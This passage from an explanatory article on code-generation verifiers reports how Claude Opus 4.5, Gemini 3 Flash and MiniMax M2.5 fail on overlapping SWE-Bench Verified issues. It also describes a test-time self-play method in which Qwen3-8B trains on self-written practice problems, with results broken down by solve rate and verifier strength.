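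Newer models also tend to fail on the same issues. Kwok and colleagues took one attempt at each SWE-Bench Verified issue from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which individually resolve 75.8–76.8% of the issues. If the models failed independently, at least one of them would succeed on 98.6% of the issues, but the actual figure was 84.4%. The attempts the verifier chose resolved 78.2%, only 1.4 points more than the best model alone.

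### Training on the problem itself

Training can also improve the generator's performance on a single problem. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote practice problems related to a target programming problem, each with its own tests and solution, and trained on them for several rounds before attempting the target. The training never used the target's verifier, so a weak verifier couldn't distort it.

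The method was tested on recent competition problems that the original model solved less than 70% of the time, but at least once in 512 attempts. Without a verifier, the share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points. The gain was smaller with a strong verifier, as the odds form predicts. Raising the solve rate from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5. This raises the limit from 30% to 60% when t/f is 1, but only from 98% to 99% when t/f is 100.

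On problems with solve rates of 10% or less, the gain was close to zero with any verifier. With the strongest verifiers, training gave slightly worse results than sampling from the original model, which still occasionally produced a correct program that the verifier could identify.
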